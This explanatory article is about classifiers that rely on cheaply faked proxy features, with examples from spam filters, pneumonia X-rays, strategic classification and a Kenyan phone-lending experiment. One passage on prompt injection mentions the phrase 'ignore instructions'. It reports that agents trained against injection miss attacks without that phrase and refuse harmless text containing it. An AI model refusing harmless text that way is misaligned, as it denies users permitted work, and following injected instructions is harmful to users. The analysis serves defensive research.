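# How to Tell Whether a Classifier Relies on Features That Attackers Can Cheaply Fake

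## Why classifiers learn proxy features and why attackers care

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, banks use them to detect fraudulent payments, and social networks use them to find posts that break the rules. Engineers build most classifiers with machine learning rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. They collect many past cases, label each one with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels.

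A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of its input. Suppose a spam filter uses only two: the sender's reputation, a score based on how recipients treated earlier mail from the same source, and the presence of ordinary business words such as "invoice" or "agenda". In the mail that the engineers collected for training, legitimate messages mostly come from reputable senders and often contain business words, while spam mostly lacks both. These patterns are called training correlations. The filter is meant to detect spam, though, and a message that mentions an invoice can still be spam. Both features are therefore proxy features, meaning properties that predict the label in the training data but are not what the classifier's makers want to detect.

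Classifiers can hardly work without proxies, and in many settings proxies do no harm. They become a problem when someone can profit from a wrong decision. A spammer needs time to build a good reputation but can type the word "invoice" in a second. An engineer who wants to know how well a filter will hold up therefore has to find out which proxies it uses and which of those an attacker can fake at a profit, and ordinary classifier tests don't show either.

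### Training picks up whatever predicts

The simplest filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to lower the error on the collected messages, regardless of why a feature predicts the label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, meaning it correlates with the label. In their model, ordinary training distinguishes features only by this correlation, not by how easily someone could alter them.

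Neither feature in the two-feature filter is perfect, so the most accurate rule for the collected mail will generally use both, including the business words. But a model can rely on an unreliable feature even when a perfect one is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built artificial data in which each example consists of 300 numbers. One number equals the label exactly. Another agrees with the label nine times in ten but is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, the standard weighted-sum model for yes-or-no labels, to 1,000 examples. It classified every training example correctly. On new data in which they had reversed the unreliable number's correlation with the label, it scored below 40%, worse than random guessing.

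When a weighted sum can separate the classes completely, many rules make no errors, and standard training moves toward the one that classifies every example correctly by at least a fixed margin with the smallest weights. The unreliable number is so large that a small weight on it gives a large margin on nine tenths of the examples. The model gets the remaining tenth right by fitting their particular noise. This combination needs smaller weights than a rule that relies mainly on the perfect number, so training moves toward it.

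Puli and colleagues chose that factor of ten, so their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Other work suggests that it is common. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts from how available it is, meaning how easily a network picks it up, and finds that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mostly theoretical analysis, finds that networks learn shortcut features faster and that these features weigh more in the output after training. This is a problem for spam filters because the presence of a word is one of the most available features, and whether the recipient wants the message is one of the least.

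### Shortcuts, and why held-out tests miss them

A decision rule built on a proxy feature is a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation between the proxy and the label breaks. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training cases. Shortcuts also work on new cases from the same source but fail on data that differ systematically. A smaller group of rules works on all three.

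The standard example is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on unseen X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image, gives 0.861 on the two-institution test. A second network identified the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions, helped in some images by a metal token that technicians place in the corner.

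The detector did learn something about pneumonia. Within Mount Sinai, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same network still scored 0.805, and within the National Institutes of Health it scored 0.733. Geirhos and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that it managed all this "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The token wasn't essential for identifying the hospital either, since most regions of an image were enough on their own.

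Zech and colleagues made the case convincing with a further experiment, in which they resampled the X-rays to control the correlation directly. With pneumonia at 5% in both institutions, the network scored 0.739 on same-source data and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia at 9.9% in Mount Sinai and 0.1% in the other, the same-source score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is hard to explain the widening gap by anything except the correlation.

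In that experiment, the test score went up as the model got worse. The standard test is to shuffle the collected cases, train on one part and test on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, because memorised details do not recur in the test cases. It misses shortcuts because shuffling puts the same mix of hospitals into both parts. The hospital then predicts pneumonia as well in the test part as in the training part, so using it raises the model's test score.

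The spam filter has the same problem. If reputation and business words predict about equally well whether mail is spam, a filter that uses only one will score about the same as a filter that uses only the other, and more mail from the same source will not show which feature a filter uses. Finding out requires data in which the correlation does not hold, and researchers have built benchmarks for this.

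### Correlated, used, cheap to fake

An engineer worried about the business words could ask three separate questions: whether they correlate with the label, whether the trained model uses them, and whether an attacker can easily fake them.

A feature can correlate with the label in the data without the model relying on it. Anyone with the labelled messages can check the correlation by counting, but reliance is how much the model's output changes because of the feature. According to Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a spurious correlation can exist in a dataset without consequence, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on it. They also distinguish two origins of these correlations. Some exist in the world, as when offices write to each other about invoices. Others come from the way somebody collected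 the data. If all the legitimate mail came from one company's archive, for example, that company's name would become a near-perfect sign that a message was legitimate.

An attacker can fake a feature if they can add it to an input or remove it without changing what the input really is. Whether they can do this depends on facts outside the classifier, such as the price of an aged email account or how much garbled text a customer will tolerate. Inspecting the classifier's weights therefore won't show whether a feature can be faked.

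A feature can correlate with the label without influencing the model, and it can influence the model without being useful to an attacker. Business words may correlate with legitimate mail while the model gives them almost no weight, in which case a spammer gains little by adding them. The model may rely heavily on sender reputation, but this may be fairly safe because reputation is slow to acquire. The pneumonia network relied on a feature that anyone could fake with a bit of metal, but nobody stood to gain by faking it.

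*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some researchers define shortcuts in terms of generalisation, and others by how easily an adversary can disturb them. The choice matters for a spam filter because business words might mark legitimate mail in every company and country, and so pass every test on new data from honest senders, but still be easy for a spammer to copy.

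Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the most damaging change from a permitted set. Whether a feature qualifies therefore depends on which changes are permitted. For images, they allowed only tiny changes to the pixels, and they showed that features too fragile to pass this test can still be real evidence of the class. They altered images just enough for a standard network to see a different class, relabelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. To a human, every altered image had the wrong label. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the fragile features must have carried true information about the classes.

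A successful attack need not work through a predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues allow for exceptions, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Even a complete list of a model's proxy features would miss these attacks.

### Why an adversary is worse than bad luck

The pneumonia network did worse in Indiana because the data there differed from its training data, for reasons unrelated to the network. Researchers call this distribution shift. Spam also shifts, but it does so because spammers respond to the filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that methods for handling drifting data allow for change over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself". They instead model the situation as a game.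 Given a message that the filter would catch, the attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if their total cost, called the manipulation cost, is less than the gain from getting through. Changing an input in this way after training is called evasion.

This makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose the filter lets through the few spam messages that happen to contain business words. Accidental shift might slightly raise or lower the share of such messages, but under attack every spammer who notices will add the words, and the rare mistake will become the usual case. The error rate on past mail gives little warning of this, because it weights each kind of mistake by how often it used to occur. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, make the general point that cross-validation and similar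 resampling methods assume future data will follow the same distribution as the data in hand, which is not true when an opponent adapts.

Retraining helps less than one might expect, and how much it helps depends on whether attackers choose their trick before or after the defender sets the filter. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that if spammers choose a trick without regard to the filter, their messages form a fixed population that the defender can sample and train on. But if spammers base the trick on the filter, each new filter leads to a new trick, so there is no fixed population to sample. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise against it.

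Neither security research nor research on shortcuts fully covers proxy features. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), covers attacks but excludes flaws such as plain inaccuracy. Research on shortcuts has mostly focused on whether models still work in new settings, such as a different hospital. Steinmann and colleagues remark that the parallels with security get little discussion.

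### Adding signs of innocence, removing signs of guilt

If a high weighted sum means spam, the filter gives positive weights to words typical of spam and negative weights to words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker can lower the sum by inserting words typical of legitimate mail, which Biggio and colleagues call good word insertion, or by disguising words typical of spam, which they call bad word obfuscation. Dalvi and colleagues describe spammers doing both by 2004, adding "non-spam" words to their emails and breaking up "spam" words with stray punctuation.

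Biggio and colleagues trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 emails, using two training methods and four vocabulary sizes, and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight performed similarly, so a designer using the usual scores could have picked any of them. The researchers then simulated an attacker who ranked the words by the size of their weights and, starting from the top, added each missing word that indicated legitimate mail and disguised each word present that indicated spam. All the spam got through after 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter. This is close to a worst case because the attacker knew every weight. The researchers also edited lists of word features rather than actual emails, so they didn't check whether the altered messages would still work as advertisements.

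That omission matters more when spammers add words than when they remove them. A spammer can usually add a paragraph of office talk and leave the sales pitch intact. Removing words is harder, because a message that advertises pills still has to convey the idea of pills. Spammers can get around this by misspelling words. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a more thorough method from 2005, when spammers began putting the whole message into an attached image, which left text filters no telltale words to find. Defenders responded with software that reads text out of images, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat it.

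Attackers can remove telltale features just as effectively against much newer systems. Developers train AI agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that phrases such as "ignore instructions" are frequent in the attack examples in this training data and rare in the harmless ones, so the models learn to treat these phrases as signs of attack. The models then miss attacks that avoid the phrases and refuse harmless text that contains them.

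## What it costs to fake a feature

A proxy feature, which researchers who study shortcuts often call "spurious", is not necessarily easy to fake. The age of an email account is a proxy, because old accounts can send spam too, but an attacker can get an old account only by waiting or by paying someone who has waited. Real evidence can also be easy to change. A spam filter should catch a message offering pills for sale, so the wording of the sales pitch is real evidence, but a spammer can reword it in a minute.

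| | Cheap to fake | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Mere proxy** | Business words such as "invoice" | Age of the sender's account |
| **Real evidence** | The wording of a sales pitch | A link to malware, in a message sent to infect the reader |

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the malware link as an example. A spammer can easily delete the link, but the message then loses its purpose. This makes the link a conserved feature, which is one that an attacker cannot change in isolation without defeating the attack's purpose.

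If an engineer removed every proxy from a spam filter and kept all the real evidence, account age would go and the wording would stay. The filter might then do better on honest mail from a new country but be easier for spammers to beat. To avoid making spammers' work easier, the engineer needs to estimate what each feature costs to fake.

### A game with a published rule

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which labels every input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has an input x and may change it to another input y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants f(y) to be the correct label for x.

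The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game reasons much like Contestant. The main difference between the games is that Jury commits to a rule in advance, knowing how Contestant will respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Jury's best rule usually differs from the rule that best fits the original data.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. An admissions board might want to use the number of books in a child's household, because it predicts how well the child does at school. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy ones that no one will read. Suppose the board wants to admit children from households that would own more than 100 books anyway, and that parents value a place at the price of 100 books. If the board requires just over 100 books, almost every household will qualify, buying books if necessary. If it requires 200, a household that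 starts with 101 will buy the missing 99, but a household that starts with 100 or fewer will not find it worthwhile. The board then admits exactly the children it wanted, although many of their parents have to buy books they don't need.

This works only because every household in the example faces the same prices and values a place equally. It also helps that the cost is simply the price of the books a household ends up with minus the price of those it already had. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this kind separable and give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rule for them. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at what each change would cost a spammer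 in lost revenue. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the guess was inaccurate and there was only a little gaming.

Some responses to a published rule are welcome. If a school admits children by a mathematics test, for example, some applicants will respond by learning mathematics. In *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call a response improvement if it changes a feature that causes the outcome the decision-maker cares about, so that the outcome changes too. They call it gaming if the feature isn't a cause and the outcome stays the same. They show that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires causal inference, which here means finding out which features cause the outcome.

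By this test, attackers can game even real evidence. A pitch's wording is evidence of spam because it results from what the sender wants to sell, but the sender can reword the pitch without changing the offer. A sender could also get a better score by giving up spam, but the filter's owner wants that outcome. For security, the relevant measure is how much effort or money it takes to change the feature while still sending spam.

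### Weight squared, divided by cost

For a classifier that adds up weighted features, a short calculation shows how weight and cost combine. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use the following version. The score is α + β′x, where x is the list of a person's features, β is the list of weights, β′x is the weighted sum and α is a constant. A higher score is better for the person. Left alone, the person has features x. They can change these to z at a cost of

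½ (z − x)′ C (z − x).

C is a table of costs. Its diagonal entries c₁, c₂, … measure how hard each feature is to change, and its other entries account for features that are easier or harder to change together. If the other entries are zero, the total cost is the sum, over all features j, of ½cⱼ times the square of the change in feature j, so doubling a change quadruples its cost.

The person picks z to make the score minus the cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more change adds as much to the cost as to the score, so β = C(z − x), which rearranges to

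z = x + C⁻¹β.

With a diagonal C, feature j moves by βⱼ/cⱼ. Each unit of movement adds βⱼ to the score, so changing feature j raises the score by βⱼ²/cⱼ, and the total increase is the sum of these terms over all features. Making the changes uses up half of that increase, and the person keeps the other half. The weight is squared because a larger weight both gives people more reason to change the feature and makes each unit of change add more to the score.

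For example, suppose the two-feature spam filter gives sender reputation a weight of 3 and business words a weight of 1, where a higher score means that a message looks more legitimate. Reputation is hard to build, so let the cost of faking it be 90, and let the cost of faking business words be 1.

| Feature | Weight β | Cost c | Change made, β/c | Rise in score, β²/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reputation | 3 | 90 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
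| Business words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who ranked the features by weight would worry about reputation first. Yet business words raise the spammer's score ten times as much.

A real filter has a threshold, so a spammer needs a particular rise in score and gains nothing from a smaller one. The comparison comes out the same. Suppose a message falls 2 points short. The spammer could raise reputation alone by two thirds of a unit, at a cost of ½ × 90 × (2/3)² = 20, or add 2 units of business words alone, at a cost of ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. The cheapest mixture costs about 1.8, with business words supplying ten elevenths of the rise in score. If the engineer removed business words from the filter and nothing else changed, the cost of getting this message through would rise from about 1.8 to 20.

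Weights and costs both depend on the units of measurement. If an engineer counts business words in tens instead of in ones, the weight becomes ten times as large and the cost a hundred times as large, but β²/c stays the same. So engineers can compare unlike features fairly by this ratio, but not by weight or cost alone.

### Who can fake it matters as well

If all senders raised their scores by 1.1, the engineer could raise the threshold by 1.1 and the filter would work as before. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues find that when everyone is equally good at gaming, easier manipulation wastes people's effort but doesn't make the predictions worse. Predictions suffer when some people are better at gaming than others, because a high score might then reflect either the right qualities or skill at gaming.

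Spam is an extreme case, since spammers study the filter and most honest senders have no idea how it works, so the whole 1.1 goes to the spammers. Sometimes a difference between the groups helps the decision-maker. If the people it wants to accept find a feature easier to change than others do, the change itself is informative, and Björkegren and colleagues' method tends to give that feature more weight. Sender reputation may be such a feature. A company whose customers want its mail gets a good reputation without trying, while a spammer has to send mail that people want for a while and then loses the reputation by spamming.

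Standard training doesn't account for how easily features can be faked, and penalising large weights, a common way to make a model more cautious, doesn't fix the problem. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two features, one more predictive but much easier to manipulate than the other. They fitted a weighted sum with LASSO, which shrinks weights and drops the features that contribute least. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the feature that was harder to fake before the one that was easier.

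Retraining can fail too. In another simulation, with three features, the most predictive one was again the cheapest to change, and manipulation was ten times as costly for a random half of the people as for the rest. Ordinary regression gave the first feature a weight of 3.01. Its average squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the manipulated data cut that weight to almost nothing and shifted it to the other features. People then manipulated those, and the error was about 1,490. The next round of retraining restored the original rule almost exactly, and after a thousand rounds the rules were still swinging back and forth. A rule that anticipated the manipulation had an error of 7.27 on the original data, far worse than ordinary regression, but 6.86 after people responded. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to make manipulation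 matter a great deal, so the size of the gap means little. But every retrained rule looked good on the data that produced it, and that result does carry over to real systems.

Even when retraining settles on a weight, it may not be the best one. In an example from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a designer who uses a weight of 0.7 and then runs a regression on the resulting data gets 0.7 back, so retraining stops there. The best weight is lower, say 0.6, because people then gain less from manipulating the feature, so they do it less and the feature becomes more informative. A regression on the new data might now give 0.75, but a designer who adopted that weight would bring the manipulation back. To keep the benefit, the designer has to keep using a smaller weight than the regression gives.

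### Measuring costs in Kenya

The costs in the spam example are made up. Björkegren and colleagues measured real ones in a field experiment in Kenya. As far as they know, they were the first to test cost-aware rules on people who were trying to game them.

They chose a setting where gaming was already a problem. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps that base the loan size on how the applicant uses the phone. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had studied one lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

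Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded calls, texts, battery level, location and app use. They installed it on the phones of 1,557 people and computed over 1,000 features from the data. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

Each week the app offered every participant a challenge. In control weeks participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered money for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers picked the behaviour and the rate at random, and sometimes charged for a behaviour instead of paying for it. Because a feature moves by β/c, dividing the rate by the change in behaviour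 gives an estimate of the cost. Participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week for each extra cent per text, with a standard error of 16, and called 0.5 more people during working hours for each extra cent per person.

These are some of the costs they estimated from all such weeks together. The unit is cents per action squared because the cost formula is quadratic.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost |
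|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 0.037 |
| Calls made | 0.48 |
| Calls received | 1.11 |
| Different people who sent a text | 6.04 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million |

Björkegren and colleagues conclude that outgoing communication is cheaper to manipulate than incoming, texts cheaper than calls, and simple counts cheaper than complex statistics such as the day-to-day variation in texts. The evidence for the first conclusion is uneven. Receiving a call cost more than twice as much as making one, but receiving a text cost hardly more than sending one. People can ask their friends to get in touch, and participants may have done this, since they sent more texts when the researchers paid for missed incoming calls.

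The difficulty of manipulation varied less between people than between behaviours. Participants who called their own technical skills advanced found manipulation about 9% easier than others did. When differences that the survey questions did not capture are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

An engineer can probably trust a finding that a feature is cheap to fake more than a finding that it is expensive. The online appendix to the published version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), lists costs for more than sixty behaviours. Using the Twitter app at least once in a week has an estimated cost of about 370,000. Under the quadratic cost formula, someone who never used Twitter would have to spend more than $1,800 worth of effort to open it once, which is absurd. The estimation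 method pushes costs upward when the data show little response, so a huge estimate means the payments on offer produced no clear change. The high estimates are also unstable. The cost of spending one more percentage point of the week near the Busara office went from 3.4 million in the preliminary estimates to 184 billion in the final ones, while the cost of sending a text hardly moved.

### What happened when people knew the rule

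In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people money for seeming to have a certain trait. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Others rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. For each trait, the researchers had trained a standard rule using LASSO and a cost-aware rule that accounted for the estimated costs. Each rule used at most three features. The researchers also randomised which participants were shown the rule. Those participants saw the payment for each behaviour and could try out different amounts in a calculator.

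The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. Calls had the largest weight, but dividing the squared weights by the costs in the table gives 0.8 cents for calls and 4.5 cents for texts sent, so a typical participant had over five times as much to gain by changing the number of texts sent. The cost-aware rule cut the penalty for each text sent to 0.107 cents, replaced texts received with a small penalty for evening texts, and reduced the weight on calls only to 0.542 cents. The sum of the squared weights divided by their costs fell from 5.4 cents to 1.2. On data from the control weeks, the cost-aware rule predicted income almost as well as the standard one.

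People who did not see a rule were bad at gaming it. Across all the challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4% when people saw the rule. Secrecy therefore helped protect the rule during each week-long challenge, but it would probably help less against someone prepared to spend months with 30 SIM cards.

Björkegren and colleagues judged each rule by its typical error in dollars. The error is the difference between what a person received under the rule and what they would have received based on their true trait. The figures below are root mean squared errors over all the traits.

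| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Cost-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed cost-aware rule had an error only 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's, and about 11% higher than its own when hidden. With both rules disclosed, the cost-aware rule's error was 11% smaller (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was only 19 cents and could easily be due to chance.

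These figures are from the October 2025 version of the study. The *American Economic Review* published the study in its ninth issue of 2026, according to EconPapers, and the August 2026 appendix lists the same four errors, so the percentages still hold.

A check in the appendix makes the 23% seem less certain. It excludes participants who had already been paid in earlier weeks for a behaviour that they met again in one of the final rules. Without them, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to help. But the hidden figure, with a standard error of 45 cents, is too noisy to show that publishing a rule makes it more accurate. The cost-aware rule still did better under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule.

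### How good the estimates need to be

The cost model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the cost-aware rules, close to the actual $4.13. It overestimated how much damage people would do by gaming a vulnerable rule, but it correctly predicted that the cost-aware rules would do better. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

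This would help engineers who can't run a field experiment, and a survey in the same study gives it some support. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses correlated weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30, and greatly understated the differences between behaviours. In the experiment, changing the number of calls made was about 14 times as costly as changing the number of texts sent, but the guesses implied a ratio of 1.4. Even so, in a simulation, a rule for income based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, though a rule for intelligence achieved none.

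A cruder approach is to leave out every feature that seems easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated this, letting LASSO choose only from behaviours that were harder to manipulate. The resulting rules were harder to game, but they lost useful information because some of the most predictive behaviours, such as the phone's average battery level, were easy to manipulate. In extreme cases, no remaining behaviour was predictive enough to include. Giving an easily faked feature a small weight can be better than giving it none, because the gain from faking it depends on the square of the weight. For example, halving the weight on business words cuts what a spammer gains from them by three quarters.

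### From volunteers to attackers

The participants in Kenya were not attackers. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, staff planned to recruit them mostly in public places such as markets, and all of them had to consent. Average payouts in the disclosed challenges were under $4 a week, too little to make it worth writing a program that sends texts all day or buying a second phone.

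This affects how costs grow as well as how large they are. The quadratic formula assumes that each further change costs more than the one before. That roughly matched how participants responded to different payments, and it makes sense for someone who has to keep finding more friends to call. But a spammer who has written a paragraph of office talk can add it to a million messages at almost no extra cost. When most of the cost comes from the first change, estimates from people making small changes by hand could make a feature look much safer than it is.

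The phone data also predicted income and intelligence only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation between people. The researchers favoured traits for which the standard and cost-aware rules differed, so the average benefit elsewhere may be smaller. The rules were unusually simple too, with three weights each, so anyone could read off how much a behaviour counted. A neural network has no single weight for business words, and their effect can depend on everything else in the message. An engineer has to measure that effect before squaring it and dividing by the cost.

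## Tests that break or plant a shortcut

Ordinary test data won't show how much a neural network filter relies on business words. An engineer can instead test the filter on messages where those words suggest the wrong label, train a model on the words alone to see how well it does, or add the words to a message and see whether the filter's label changes.

### Cases where the proxy misleads

Suppose an engineer tests a filter on 2,000 messages and sorts them into four groups by whether they are spam and whether they contain business words.

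| Group | Messages | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, with business words | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Legitimate, without | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Spam, with business words | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Spam, without | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| All messages | 2,000 | 1,922 | 96.1% |

The worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 40% for spam with business words. This failure barely lowers the average because such spam makes up only 2.5% of the messages. If every spammer added business words, and the filter caught the same share of the new messages as of the 50 in the table, it would catch 400 of the 1,000 spam messages instead of 951.

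In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, the best-known image benchmark of this kind, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, had an ocean or lake behind them, and 95% of landbirds had a forest. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 images. A standard image network trained on this data had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. It had classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, so checking the training data for failing groups would have found none.

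Estimates for rare groups are imprecise. With only 50 messages, the 40% in the spam example has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting half of each kind of bird on each background in the test images. They then weighted the groups by their share of the training data to calculate the average. They could balance the groups because they made the images themselves. An engineer with a fixed archive of mail is limited to the examples of each group that it contains.

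A model can also do badly on a group because the group's members are hard to classify or rare in the training data. To see how much of the failure came from the training method, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimise error on the worst group, and stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0% and average accuracy was 93.2%. Ordinary training, also stopped early, gave almost the same average, 93.8%, but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Both networks learned from the same images, so the birds themselves can't have been too hard to recognise.

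*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents a test for language models in which the pattern of errors reveals the shortcut. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a common training set for this task, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that fit this rule and 261 that broke it. A model that relies on the rule would wrongly conclude that "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge".

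Their benchmark, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Some test the plain word-overlap rule, and others test narrower versions in which the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete clause of it. The shortcut always gives the answer "yes", which is correct for only half of the pairs. A model that relies on the shortcut should therefore do very well on one half and very badly on the other, while a model that is just weak at the task should make mistakes in both.

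The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested were nearly perfect where the shortcut worked and mostly scored below 10% where it failed, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest language model of the four, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI tests but 0% on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object. Online workers also found HANS hard, but their scores on its two halves were similar, at 75% and 77%.

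Adding similar examples to the training data mostly fixed the problem. In one experiment, however, the added data included passive sentences only where the right answer was "no". BERT then scored 0% on passives where the right answer was "yes", probably because it had learned to answer "no" to all passives.

These are old models, but newer and larger ones aren't reliably better. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that classify an image by finding the caption that fits it best. One of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can tell city cars, such as sports cars, from country cars, such as pickups. The background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each also be city or country, which makes eight groups. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet,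 a standard test of image recognition, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups. Across all 194 models, worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.05 with model size.

A model could score 31.2% on a question with two answers, which is worse than guessing, by favouring one answer for every image without looking at the background, so it helps to compare groups that share a label. The spam filter in the example caught 98% of spam without business words and 40% of spam with them. Either the words caused the drop, or something that tends to accompany them did. For instance, spam that mentions invoices may come from more careful senders.

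The bigger problem for a defender is that somebody has to choose the proxies in advance and label every test case for them, while a spammer can use a feature that nobody labeled. Each extra yes-or-no proxy also doubles the number of groups, so ten proxies and two labels make 2,048 groups, most of which would be empty in a real archive. Zheng, Ye and Zhang add in *ShortcutProbe* that these labels are expensive and miss subtle cues, such as particular pixels that a classifier relies on.

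### Models that see too little

In a partial-input test, the engineer withholds the information that should decide the answer and trains a model on the rest. The rest might be a message's length and sending time for spam, or the publisher's name for news articles labelled true or false. If the model does much better than guessing, the data contain a proxy for the label. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone was a test of this kind.

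Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ran such a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, each with one true answer and one false one. They trained a logistic regression on six properties of the answer text, including its length, the number of negations and the frequency of hedging words. Without using the questions, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. When they left out the number of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negations are partly a legitimate cue, since the correct response to a misconception is often "no". The length cue in HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, is harder to justify. The made-up answers in its question-answering part average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six properties separate them with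 an AUC of 0.973.

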